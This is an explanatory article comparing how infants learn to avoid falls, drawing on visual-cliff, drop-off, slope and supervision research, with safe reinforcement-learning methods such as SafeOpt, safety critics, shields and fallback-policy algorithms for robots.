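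Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about severity. The experimenter prevented the infants from hitting the bottom, so the deeper drop never hurt more. The difference in potential harm was also modest. If a 10 kg infant's centre of mass is 42 cm above its feet, a fall from standing to the lower surface releases about 58 joules over the shallow drop and 111 over the deep one. A fall from a balcony 3 metres up would release 335. Kretch and Adolph suggested testing a wider range of heights.

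In Franchak and Adolph's experiment with narrow openings, infants took care to avoid falling off a walkway but not to avoid getting stuck. This might seem to contradict the bridge result, because if infants ignore consequences, they should be equally careful about both accidents.

Infants who risked getting stuck kept pushing into the same impossible openings without improving. Those who risked falling were sometimes too cautious, refusing openings about 3 cm wider than they needed. The type of penalty had no detectable effect on infants' decisions when openings were clearly large enough or clearly too small.

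The two results fit together if infants distinguish between *kinds* of accident but not between milder and worse accidents of the same kind. Suppose an infant attempts something when

$$B > (1-P)\,C,$$

where $B$ is the value of reaching the other side, $P$ is the chance of success and $C$ is the cost of failure. An adult's $C$ would depend on both the kind of accident and how far there is to fall. The infants' $C$ seems to be low for getting stuck and high for falling off an edge, but about the same for a 17 cm drop as for a 71 cm one. This combines results from different infants at slightly different ages, and no experiment has varied both the kind of accident and its severity for the same infants.

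Infants may also begin to understand that heights are dangerous before they use that understanding to decide where to walk. *Dangerous Ground* reports that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger when they watch others act. The researchers varied the depth of the trenches that a character jumped over, which changed how bad a fall would be without changing how hard the jump was. This doesn't overturn the bridge result, because watching a character on a screen is a different task from deciding whether to cross a bridge.

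### Are infants afraid of heights?

The traditional explanation for why infants avoid an edge is fear. It comes mainly from experiments with the *visual cliff*, a glass-topped table that Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk made widely known in 1960. A patterned surface lies directly under the glass on one side and about 1.2 metres below it on the other, so the infant seems to face a drop. Joseph Campos and his colleagues used the visual cliff to argue that infants become wary of heights through moving around by themselves. In one of their experiments, 35% of infants who had been crawling for 11 days avoided the deep side, compared with 65% of infants of similar age who had been crawling for 41 days.

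Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian (1992), in *Early Experience and Emotional Development*, reported that infants who had moved about in a wheeled baby walker were wary of heights. An infant with an orthopaedic disability showed no wariness for as long as he couldn't move around by himself. These findings are evidence against the idea that fear of heights is innate or appears at a certain age regardless of experience.

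A later experiment provides stronger evidence that moving around causes the change. Researchers randomly assigned infants who couldn't yet crawl to practise driving a small powered cart or to get no such practice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Do Babies Learn to Be Wary of Heights?*, only the drivers' hearts beat faster at the apparent drop. In *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) explain this by how infants use vision to balance. Infants who move around learn to rely on seeing nearby surfaces stream past at the edges of their view. At a drop-off, those surfaces are suddenly far away and barely seem to move, which makes the infants feel unsteady.

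To test this explanation, the researchers measured how much infants swayed when the side walls of a small room moved around them. Practice in the cart made infants sway more, and it made them warier of the drop only to the extent that it increased their swaying. In preliminary results from another experiment, experienced crawlers were more likely to cross the deep side between patterned walls, which supply some of the missing visual information, than between plain white ones.

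Adolph, Kretch and LoBue (2014) argue instead, in *Fear of Heights in Infants?*, that researchers have confused avoidance with fear. An infant may avoid a drop because it perceives that it can't get down, just as an adult may decline to jump a wide stream without being afraid of water. The experienced walkers in the drop-off study refused to walk over large drops but found other ways down, which SRCD's *Infants' Avoidance of Drop-Off Reflects Specific Motor Ability, Not Fear* (2012) takes as a sign that they weren't afraid. Infants likewise approached the narrow ledge and poked a foot into the opening before refusing.

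Adolph's main argument is that with each new posture, infants must learn again which ground is too risky. If a fear of heights kept them safe, it should do so in every posture. "You shouldn't see four different learning curves", she told The World for *Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible* (2015), referring to sitting, crawling, cruising and walking.

Visual cliff experiments conflict on this point. In a 2005 experiment by Witherington, Campos and others, newly walking infants avoided the deep side more consistently than crawlers of the same age. But in a 1980 experiment, crawlers who had avoided the deep side rolled across it moments later in a wheeled baby walker. The glass also makes the results hard to interpret. The drop looks dangerous but the glass feels solid, so an infant can lean on it or put a hand over the edge and then retreat, while the same movement at a real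 drop would cause a fall. The 2005 experiment counted an infant as crossing only when all four limbs were on the deep side.

Anderson and colleagues reply that the glass can't be creating the effect, because infants increasingly avoid the deep side as they gain experience, even though they can feel that it is solid. They add that mothers report that new crawlers will plunge off a bed at home but avoid such drops within two to four weeks. Adolph's studies on real slopes also link experience to avoidance, so the link is well supported, but it is equally compatible with either explanation.

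Both sides of the argument over fear agree that infants have to learn to avoid drops, that they learn this by moving around on their own, that falls contribute little, and that balance plays a central role. The faster heartbeat is good evidence that an apparent drop affects infants in some way beyond what they choose to do, but it doesn't show that they feel fear or that the feeling would stop them from stepping forward. A new walker might feel uneasy at an edge and still badly misjudge the risk. For safety, infants' behaviour at real drops matters more, and any wariness novice walkers had was too weak to keep them on the platform.

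### The dangerous weeks after a new skill

Infants gain control of a new movement before they can judge where it will work. *Infant Drowning Prevention* describes this lag with water, which looks like a surface but won't support a crawling infant. Walking makes the lag especially dangerous because it takes infants further and faster to edges they can't yet judge. SRCD reports Adolph's advice that people designing safety measures should pay special attention to newly emerging skills. Months of watching a skilled crawler back carefully down from the sofa give a parent good reason to trust the infant's judgment when crawling, but not once the infant begins to walk.

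A rough calculation shows that a novice's own judgement could provide little protection. Suppose a new walker reaches the top of an unguarded staircase twice a day and steps off 5% of the time, a tenth of the rate at the 90 cm drop, since nobody at home is coaxing it forward. The chance of getting through 30 days without a fall is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. Far fewer than 95% of toddlers fall down stairs in their first month of walking, so something must be keeping them away from the edge or catching them when they reach it. Whatever protects them must also distinguish a staircase from a doorstep, because infants treat shallow and deep drops so similarly.

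## Algorithms that estimate danger before the agent acts

Infants practise balancing on ordinary floors and can later apply what they learn to slopes they have never tried. An RL agent can also avoid an error it has never made if it can infer the danger from prior knowledge, such as measurements of nearby settings, records of earlier failures or a model of how it moves. How much safety an algorithm can guarantee depends on how good that knowledge is.

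### Widening a safe set one trial at a time

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from at least one setting known to be safe and works outwards. It keeps a *safe set* of the settings it has grounds to treat as safe so far, and tries only those.

Suppose a robot has to find out how fast it can walk. On each trial it walks at one speed $x$ and measures its balance margin, the smallest distance in centimetres between the edge of its foot and the point where its weight presses on the floor. At a margin of zero the foot begins to tip. The designers know that 0.2 metres per second is safe, but nobody has tried anything faster.

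SafeOpt estimates the margin at untried speeds with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every speed a prediction $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The uncertainty is small near speeds the robot has tried and grows with distance from them. How quickly it grows depends on a *length scale* that the designers choose beforehand. A speed counts as safe if even a pessimistic estimate of its margin is acceptable:

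$$\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge 0.$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the algorithm more cautious. This example uses a $\beta$ of 2 and a length scale of 0.4 metres per second. Before any trial, the model predicts a margin of zero at every speed, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The table gives the pessimistic estimate at each speed after each of three trials, leaving out measurement noise.

| Speed (m/s) | After 0.2 m/s (margin 6 cm) | After 0.4 m/s (margin 5 cm) | After 0.6 m/s (margin 3 cm) |
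|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.6 | −2.7 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | −4.4 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | −5.6 | −3.7 | −0.6 |

After the first trial, the estimate is positive up to about 0.47 metres per second, so 0.4 is the fastest speed in the table that the robot may try. SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might widen the safe set or turn out to be the best, and picks the one with the most uncertain estimate, which here is 0.4. The result of that trial allows the robot to try 0.6, and the result at 0.6 allows it to try 0.7. The robot can avoid 0.8 without ever having fallen at that speed.

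The original algorithm also limits how steeply the margin can fall between neighbouring speeds. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, dropped that limit in their experiments and used the Gaussian process alone, as in the table. They tuned two settings of a real quadrotor's flight controller, starting from a pair that flew badly but safely. Some possible settings would certainly have crashed the quadrotor. In 30 flights, the algorithm found a much better controller without trying any setting below the safety threshold.

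Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designers choose, *every* trial will be safe and the algorithm will eventually come close to the best setting it can reach safely. This guarantee covers the whole learning process, unlike a limit on the risk of each trial. But it requires a safe starting point, a limit on how irregular the safety function can be, and well-behaved measurement noise.

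The best setting that SafeOpt can reach safely may also be much worse than the best setting overall. Suppose the robot is unstable between 1 and 1.5 metres per second but could run steadily at 2. SafeOpt would never discover running, because it can't cross the dangerous range. An infant that treated every fall as unacceptable would face the same obstacle between crawling and walking. To learn to walk under SafeOpt's rule, it would have to count only harmful falls as unsafe.

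### When the safety estimate is wrong

The choice of length scale strongly affects which speeds count as safe. With a value of 0.8 instead of 0.4, the algorithm would have counted every speed up to 0.73 metres per second as safe after the first trial alone, with no additional evidence. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed such values before their experiments, because fitting them to the data as it arrives can make the estimates unreliable. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of this family of methods, cites a case in which badly chosen values led to safety violations.

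The choice of $\beta$ is another problem, because the values that the proofs require are often too cautious to be practical. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that every earlier implementation they knew of had instead used a rule of thumb, usually 2, which gives up the guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a constant $\beta$ roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over all of them. With $\beta$ = 2, a setting at the edge of the safe set has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe even if the model is correct, so 30 independent trials there would have about an even chance of including at least one failure. Real trials are neither independent nor all at the edge, so the true risk would usually be lower, but 30 flights without a failure don't show that it is negligible.

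Restoring the guarantee requires an upper bound on the safety function's *norm*, which measures how irregular the function is. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can't currently derive such a bound from what they usually know about a machine. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a guess that is too low can easily lead to safety violations, and one that is too high can leave the algorithm stuck at its starting point.

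*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Fiedler and colleagues avoid the norm with an algorithm that needs only a limit on the measurement error and a limit on how fast the safety function can change. In the walking example, suppose the margin can't fall by more than 2 cm for each extra 0.1 metres per second, and readings are accurate to within 1 cm. A reading of 6 cm at 0.2 metres per second then guarantees a margin of at least zero up to 0.45 metres per second. An engineer may be able to justify both limits from physics or a detailed simulation. However, if the robot's legs resonate at a certain speed, the margin could drop much faster than the assumed limit.

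Noise can also break the guarantee. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) point out in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* that most of these algorithms assume noise is equally strong everywhere and rarely extreme, which is often untrue. They proved safety for a version that allows occasional large errors and tested it on a simulated robot arm.

### Learning to predict failure

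SafeOpt chooses a few settings between trials, but a walking robot also has to choose an action many times a second. A *safety critic* is a learned estimate of the chance that an action will lead to failure. It satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the current state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action that the policy will take there. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1, $Q$ is the probability of ever failing. A lower value gives less weight to failures further ahead.

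Suppose leaning forward makes a robot fall immediately 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, the robot ends up tilted, and under its current policy it then falls in 30% of those cases. The total risk of falling after leaning forward is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) used a safety critic to decide which of two policies controls the robot. Before the robot starts its task, the critic learns from a set of recorded actions that includes failures. People can stage the failures under supervision or take them from the robot's earlier work. The same data train a recovery policy, whose only objective is to lower the estimated risk. During the task, the task policy proposes an action. If the critic estimates that the action's risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

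As a result, the task policy could keep proposing the same dangerous action without learning what follows from it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the outcome as though the proposed action had caused it, so the task policy learns that proposing this action leads to whatever the recovery policy achieves.

On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the best of five earlier methods. On a real surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images, it did three times better than the next best method. Violations still occurred, however. The method protects the robot only if the critic's estimates are correct and the recovery policy reduces the risk, and neither is guaranteed.

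The critic's estimates also depend on the policy. If the robot became better at recovering from a tilt, so that it fell on only 5% of attempts, the risk of leaning forward would drop from 0.37 to 0.145. With a threshold of 0.2, that action would no longer be forbidden. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, found a related problem when they trained a critic on an agent's entire history. Cautious actions could look dangerous because the early policy had followed them with reckless ones. They therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic was already restricting.

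A critic that overestimates danger slows learning, but one that underestimates it is worse. A critic trained on a skilled policy will underestimate the danger to a clumsy one. An infant who has just started walking makes this kind of mistake when they step off an edge they would have avoided as a crawler, because they spent months learning to judge edges while crawling.

Srinivasan and colleagues compare their method to how children learn to walk while limiting how often and how badly they get hurt. The agent first learns about danger where failures are tolerable, such as in simulation, at low speed or with a person present. It then uses the resulting critic while it learns a harder task. The comparison suits experienced walkers better than beginners, who are safe partly for other reasons, such as their small size.

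### Checking actions against a model

A *shield* checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the motors. It uses a model of the robot to predict what the action would do, lets safe actions through, and replaces the others.

A shield has to look further ahead than the next moment. Suppose a robot is 30 cm from the top of a staircase, its shield checks an action every tenth of a second, and the model gives a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared. The policy proposes moving at 0.8 metres per second. The robot would still be 22 cm from the edge after a tenth of a second, so a shield that checked only its next position would let the action through. But stopping from that speed takes

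$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.8^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.32 \text{ metres},$$

and by then nothing could keep the robot from going over the edge. At 0.5 metres per second, it would have 25 cm left and need only 12.5 cm to stop, so a good shield would allow that speed.

If the model's errors stay within a known limit and every state that the shield allows has a safe way out, the shield guarantees that the robot stays in states from which it can save itself, however badly the policy behaves. On a wet floor, though, the robot might brake at only 0.4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 0.5 metres per second would then take 31 cm, and the robot would fall down the stairs after an action that the shield had approved. Designers can plan for the worst floor they expect, but the robot will then have to keep further from the stairs on every floor.

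Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that shields and related methods assume approximate knowledge of how the system moves or precise knowledge of the constraints. Such knowledge is often impossible to provide for a robot that works from camera images, but easier to provide for a slow, well-understood system. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) added a safety layer to a learning controller for three water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. The layer prevented any violation in about 2,000 seconds of operation. Without it, one level dipped to 44.8%. Because this violation was very small, the test shows little about how well such a layer would protect a robot that can fall in under a second.

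Many shields also rely on a safe action that is always available, such as braking. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that performs poorly but keeps the total penalty for unsafe behavior within a set limit. Designers can train this policy in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent then learns a better policy on the real system, with the cautious one as a fallback that takes over whenever the agent risks exceeding the limit.

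SOOPER decides this at every step. It adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy:

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

The agent takes the proposed action if the cost incurred so far plus the action's estimated further cost is below the budget $d$. Otherwise, it takes the action chosen by the cautious policy. For example, if the budget is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 4, and discounting is negligible, it may take an action with an estimated further cost of 5 but not one with an estimated further cost of 7.

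To make these estimates, SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict how the system will respond to each action. Where their predictions disagree, it raises its estimate of the danger, so it treats unfamiliar situations as more dangerous. The agent practises mainly inside this learned model. A practice episode ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives only the reward that this policy is expected to earn from there. This gives the agent an incentive to find safe behaviour that earns more. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, which leads it to gather data that will improve the model and allow more actions later.

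Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and performance approaches the best possible within the constraint. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe for every version of the system consistent with the initial knowledge. It also assumes known limits on how fast the system's response can change and on how irregular it is, including the same kind of norm bound that SafeOpt uses. The experiments replace those limits with disagreement among neural networks, so they test a practical approximation of the algorithm in the proof.

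In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the cautious policy on a system that differed from the one where the agent would learn, for example in the strength of its motors. In all five, SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training and performed at least as well as every other method that stayed within budget. When the researchers added random disturbances of up to a quarter of the largest possible command, SOOPER still stayed within budget and performed about as well as before.

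The real-world test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car's average score for unsafe behaviour stayed within the allowed limit throughout, and by the end the car earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy. A second version also stayed within the limit, using a cautious policy learned from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator.

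The researchers counted a violation only when the total penalty exceeded a set limit, so the car could hit a few tyres gently without committing one. The benchmark's walking tasks constrain the position or speed of the joints, not falls. Wendl and colleagues leave for future work limits on the probability of reaching particular dangerous states, which a humanoid would need if it must never fall down a staircase. They also leave learning without resets, which an infant has to do.

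The cautious policy also helped the agent learn. When the researchers replaced it with a hand-written braking rule in one simulated task, the agent stayed within budget but learned more slowly. Agents that learned the task from scratch, with the cautious policy only as a safeguard, didn't master it in the 200 episodes available.

### Learning to stay safe before learning to explore

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tried to prevent every mistake, though without a proof that their method would. They chose two simulated systems that fail if the agent does nothing: a cart that balances a pole by moving along a track, and a drone. A mistake occurs when the pole tips more than about 23 degrees, the drone tips more than 30, or either machine leaves its permitted area.

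The agent first learns only how to stay safe. It starts from a wide variety of states, including awkward ones, and learns to return to a stable region. It also learns two kinds of critic. One estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to reach the stable region, and the other estimates how close the agent would come to failure on the way. The second uses the worst moment along the path instead of a total, so a long safe stretch can't offset one disaster. Both critics predict a range of outcomes, and the method uses the average of the worst 10%.

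The safety policy then stays fixed while a new policy learns to reach goals. On the cart, the safety policy takes over when the pessimistic estimate of the time needed to recover exceeds 70 steps, or when the system would come too close to failure. It returns control when the estimate for the new policy's proposed action drops below 30 steps. At first the new policy acts at random, so the safety policy chooses most of the actions.

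The researchers trained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three runs of 500,000 steps. The worst run had 27 mistakes, or one in about 18,500 steps, and some runs had none. The drone made at most seven mistakes in each of nine runs of a million steps, and none in some of them. An ordinary agent with no safety policy made far more mistakes in both systems. But it reached about 98% of the cart's goals, compared with 70% for the safe agent, partly because the safety policy kept the cart away from goals near the ends of the track. With the drone, the safe agent reached nearly as many goals as the ordinary one.

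These counts leave out the safety policies' mistakes during their own training, which lasted at least two million steps per policy. The counts also depend heavily on how well that training went. One of the cart's safety policies led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, while another led to more than 25 in one run. Since an episode lasts at most 500 steps, the three clean runs amount to 3,000 episodes. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one mistake in 1,000 episodes.

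In every failure on the cart, the safety policy had taken over, but too late. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed sharply just before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had rarely encountered those states in training. The new policy reached them because it had a different goal. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose switching earlier when the critics' estimates differ, much as SOOPER does when its models' predictions differ, and continuing to train the safety policy during exploration.

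Setting both of the cart's thresholds to 30 steps prevented all mistakes, but the cart then reached very few goals. Setting both to 70 was disastrous. For the drone, using one threshold for both switches was safer than using two, the opposite of the result for the cart. An engineer can find the right values by trial and error in simulation, but not on a robot that must be safe from the start. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* raises the same objection to tuning SafeOpt.

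### What the new walker lacks

All of these guarantees depend on knowledge that must be supplied before learning begins. Novice walkers have very little of it. They have no reliable model of their balance when upright, and they have no completely safe starting point, since they sometimes fall even on flat floors. Engineers often get this knowledge from simulators, where a robot can fail millions of times. Infants can get it through real practice because most of their falls do little harm.

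New walkers do have a cautious policy, since they can crawl or slide down many slopes that they can't walk down. But they seem to lack a reliable signal for when to use it, and a safe alternative is of little use to a learner without such a signal. When researchers placed infants on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, the infants often stood up and walked over the edge.

The two newer algorithms, SOOPER and the method of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues, handle a change of policy better than infants do. Both estimate whether the cautious policy could still rescue the agent, not whether the new policy is skilled enough to continue. The new policy can therefore change completely without making the estimate out of date. The estimate can still fail if the new policy leads the agent somewhere unfamiliar, as happened with the cart, or if the robot's body changes, as a growing infant's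 does.

Algorithms can also take account of how bad an accident would be, if their designers specify it. Infants deciding whether to cross a narrow bridge, by contrast, were no more careful above a deep drop than above a shallow one. In the race-car task, the penalty for hitting a tyre is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed of a collision quadruples the penalty. But the penalty depends only on the car's motion, so hitting something fragile would bring no greater penalty than hitting a tyre at the same speed.

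Sometimes an algorithm can't certify any of its options as safe. When Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to changing conditions, such as different flying speeds, they had the algorithm stop and ask an expert in such cases. A novice walker at the top of a staircase often doesn't stop, so someone else has to notice the danger.

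## Caregivers who catch, advise and withdraw support, and their machine counterparts

A caregiver who sees an infant heading for the stairs can grab the infant or shout a warning. Over the following months, the caregiver also has to step in less, or the child won't learn to manage stairs alone. Psychologists call this *scaffolding*, in which a more capable partner adjusts support to the learner's skill, withdrawing it as the skill grows. Engineers have tried catching robots and withdrawing support from them over time, and some algorithms request advice from people. Novice walkers depend mostly on being caught because they make poor use of advice.

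### A mother's face across the visual cliff

Infants who are unsure about a toy, a stranger or a drop may check a caregiver's reaction before deciding what to do, which psychologists call *social referencing*. The best-known evidence is a 1985 experiment in which Sorce, Emde, Campos and Klinnert put 12-month-old crawlers on the visual cliff, with an apparent drop of 30 cm under the glass, while each mother stood silently on the far side and held one facial expression. *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice*, by Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues, reports that 74% of the infants crossed when the mother looked joyful and 73% when she looked interested, but only 11% when she looked angry and none when she looked fearful.

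Karasik and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this result means a parent could stop an infant at a real edge, such as the top of a staircase, with a look. Of the 17 infants who saw a fearful face, 11 went over the brink onto the glass before retreating, and at a real edge they would have fallen. Sorce and his co-workers chose a 30 cm drop because they thought it would leave infants uncertain, but that is more than most 12-month-old crawlers can manage. About 40% of the infants also dropped out of the study, perhaps because a silent mother with a frozen face is upsetting.

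The effect of a happy face has been hard to reproduce. In a 1987 experiment, 63% of infants stayed off an apparent drop of 26 cm although their mothers looked happy. In a 2004 experiment, infants took an average of 215 seconds to cross towards a happy face, while trials in the original experiment lasted only 120 seconds. These results don't bear directly on fearful faces, which matter more for safety. For fearful faces, the main problem is the 11 infants whom the glass kept from falling.

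### Advice at a real edge

Karasik and colleagues tested the same idea without the glass. They tested 30 infants on the adjustable drop-off: 11 experienced crawlers and 10 novice walkers, all 12 months old, and 9 experienced walkers aged 18 months. Once they knew each infant's limit, they took away the toys and snacks and asked the mothers to coax the infant over the edge on some trials and to prevent them from going on others. The mothers could use any words, gestures and expressions they liked. The drop was 1 cm, 90 cm, the infant's limit, or 6 cm more or less than that limit.

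The experienced walkers followed their mothers' advice only on drops at the limit of their ability, where they were more likely to walk if encouraged. They stepped down the 1 cm drop even when their mothers told them not to, and rarely walked over the large drops even when their mothers called them. The experienced crawlers were similar, except that a warning also kept them from going over some drops they could manage. The novice walkers went over drops beyond their limit slightly more often when warned than when encouraged, though a warning had some effect at 90 cm.

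Mothers gave the same kinds of advice in two experiments on slopes, which produced much the same pattern. Adolph and colleagues tested 12-month-olds, and Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues tested 24 experienced walkers aged 18 months. The table shows how often infants tried to crawl or walk down.

| Infants | Obstacle | Mother encourages | Mother discourages | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice walkers | Drop 6 cm beyond their limit | 55% | 64% | Karasik and colleagues |
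| Novice walkers | 90 cm drop | 45% | 30% | Karasik and colleagues |
| Novice walkers | 50-degree slope | 75% | 48% | Adolph and colleagues |
| Experienced crawlers | 4-degree slope | 98% | 75% | Adolph and colleagues |
| Experienced walkers | Slope at their limit | 74% | 27% | Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues |

Ten infants each had one or two trials per condition, so a single extra attempt could account for most of the difference in the first row. That difference doesn't mean that warnings make novices bolder. At the two most extreme obstacles, a warning reduced attempts by about a third.

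The novices did seem to notice the warnings. In Karasik and colleagues' experiment, infants in every group waited almost twice as long at the edge when their mothers discouraged them. On slopes, the novice walkers waited an average of about five seconds when discouraged and two when encouraged. An adult moving at 1.5 metres per second can cover 4.5 metres in those three extra seconds, so a shout may do more good by delaying the infant until someone arrives than by changing its mind.

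To explain why infants with more experience use the advice better, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues argue that infants rely on other people when their own senses leave them unsure. None of the 24 experienced walkers simply obeyed. In a later experiment that Karasik and colleagues describe, 18-month-olds wore slippery Teflon-soled shoes, which made even shallow slopes hard to judge, and they began to follow their mothers' advice on shallow slopes too. A novice at a 90 cm drop ought to be very unsure but doesn't appear to be. Karasik and colleagues conclude that novices recognise neither the danger nor their own ignorance of it, since otherwise they would have followed their mothers' advice at every drop.

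Any learner that has to ask for help may fail to ask when it wrongly judges an action to be safe. One version of SafeOpt, for example, stops and consults an expert when it can't certify any option as safe. If its model is wrong and it certifies an unsafe option, it won't consult the expert. Help on request protects a learner that knows roughly where its knowledge ends, and novice walkers don't know this.

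These experiments may underestimate how well warnings work at home. The researchers told mothers to ignore the size of the drop, so an infant heard "no" at a harmless 1 cm step and, on other trials, cheerful encouragement to walk over a large drop. Infants had some reason to discount such advice. The mothers also knew that an experimenter would catch the infant, and a frightened parent's scream may be harder to ignore. But the experienced infants heard equally unhelpful advice and still stayed off the large drops.

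In the earlier staircase calculation, an unprotected new walker had about a 5% chance of getting through 30 days without a fall. If someone shouted a warning every time, and this prevented a third of the falls, the chance would rise only to about 13%. Catching the infant on 90% of the occasions when it stepped off would raise the chance to 74%, and catching it on 99% would raise it to about 97%. Beginners need a very reliable person close enough to catch them.

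### Does supervision prevent injuries?

Researchers who study supervision usually distinguish how closely an adult pays attention, how near the adult is, and whether the watching is continuous. An attentive adult can warn a child from a distance but has to be near to catch the child.

A caregiver's nearness seems to matter most. Researchers interviewed the parents of 222 injured children under five and compared the moment of injury with an hour earlier. Among children treated in an emergency department, the odds of being beyond the caregiver's reach were about three times as high at the moment of injury. Among those admitted to hospital, the odds were more than eleven times as high, though this figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 3 to 49. Comparing each child with itself rules out fixed differences between families, such as income. But the child's activity may also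 have changed during that hour, for example from eating lunch to climbing, and parents had to remember both moments after a frightening event.

Watching a child is often not enough to prevent a fall. *Supervision of young children with fall injuries* covers 108 children under seven treated for falls in an emergency department. Of their caretakers, 45% had been watching the child, usually constantly, and another 13% had been holding or playing with the child. Only 9% reported no supervision at all. Many adults therefore saw the fall and couldn't stop it, but without a comparison group of children who didn't fall, these percentages can't show whether watching reduces the risk.

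Most of the evidence on deaths comes from drownings in Bangladesh. *Compliance to playpen usages to enhance parental supervision of under-five children* describes a peak in drownings at about age one, when newly mobile infants wander away from the adults watching them. *Caregiver Supervision Practices and Risk of Childhood Unintentional Injury Mortality in Bangladesh* (Khatlani, Alonge and colleagues, 2017) compared 126 young children who had died of injuries, mostly by drowning, with 378 living children. The odds of having been unsupervised were 3.3 times as high for the children who died, according to the review *Prevention of childhood unintentional injuries in low- and middle-income countries*.

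A much larger project tried to change supervision. *Large-scale evaluation of interventions designed to reduce childhood Drownings in rural Bangladesh* (Alonge, Bishai and colleagues, 2020) reports on 3,205 village crèches that were open from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m., when most drownings happened. Two trained workers in each crèche had to keep every child within reach and in sight. Across the study area, drownings among children under four fell from 87 to 43 per 100,000 a year. The researchers estimate that the risk of drowning fell by 88% for children whose families were offered a crèche place but no playpen.

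That 88% is probably too high. To get a baseline, Alonge and colleagues sorted the households from the earlier census by the help they later received. All 78 drownings they could classify were in the crèche-only group, and none were among the 8,592 children whose households later received both a crèche place and a playpen. If the risk had been equal, the second group would have had about 14 deaths, so zero is very unlikely to be chance. Either the households differed greatly or the sorting went wrong, and either way the crèche-only baseline is suspect. The project also didn't assign families at random. Recorded drownings among babies under one rose from 2 in the year before it began to 19 in the two years after, which Alonge and colleagues couldn't explain.

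The timing of the deaths is more convincing evidence. Every drowning among children in the crèche programme happened outside the four hours when the crèches were open, although those had been the most dangerous hours of the day. Even this doesn't isolate the effect of supervision, because a crèche also has secured doors and keeps children away from ponds.

The evidence on serious falls is thinner. *Determinants of severe fall-related injuries among children and youth* (2026) reviewed 20 studies covering 412,330 severe falls. Only three possible influences appeared in more than one study: the wealth of the area, ethnicity, and urban or rural residence. Supervision was not among them. It is reasonable to believe that a nearby adult prevents bad falls, since experimenters routinely catch infants at laboratory drops, but nobody has a good estimate of how many an ordinary caregiver prevents at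 home.

### How much parents allow

Parents also have to decide what an infant may try without help. Ishak, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2007), in *Ensuring Safety and Providing Challenge*, asked the mothers and fathers of 34 crawling 11-month-olds to adjust the slope of a ramp by remote control. On average, parents chose 24 degrees as the steepest slope they thought their infant could crawl down, 37 degrees as the steepest they thought it would try, and 22 degrees as the steepest they would allow from across the room. Parents thus expected their infants to be reckless and set the limit slightly below what they thought the infants could do.

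Parents who expected their infant to crawl better would allow steeper slopes, but how reckless they expected the infant to be made no detectable difference. Scaffolding should work this way, giving more freedom as skill grows. Ishak and colleagues point out that parents are more daring in other areas, such as language and play, where they encourage infants to attempt things beyond their ability and a mistake does no harm.

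The safety margin was small, however, and parents applied it unevenly. A parent's repeated answers to the same question typically varied by nearly 3 degrees, more than the average margin of 2 degrees. Fathers were more permissive than mothers, with 41% of fathers and 15% of mothers willing, on average, to allow a slope steeper than they thought the infant could manage. The margins of an infant's two parents were almost unrelated. An infant's protection may therefore depend on which parent is present. Ishak and colleagues didn't test the infants themselves, so nobody knows how accurate the parents' estimates were.

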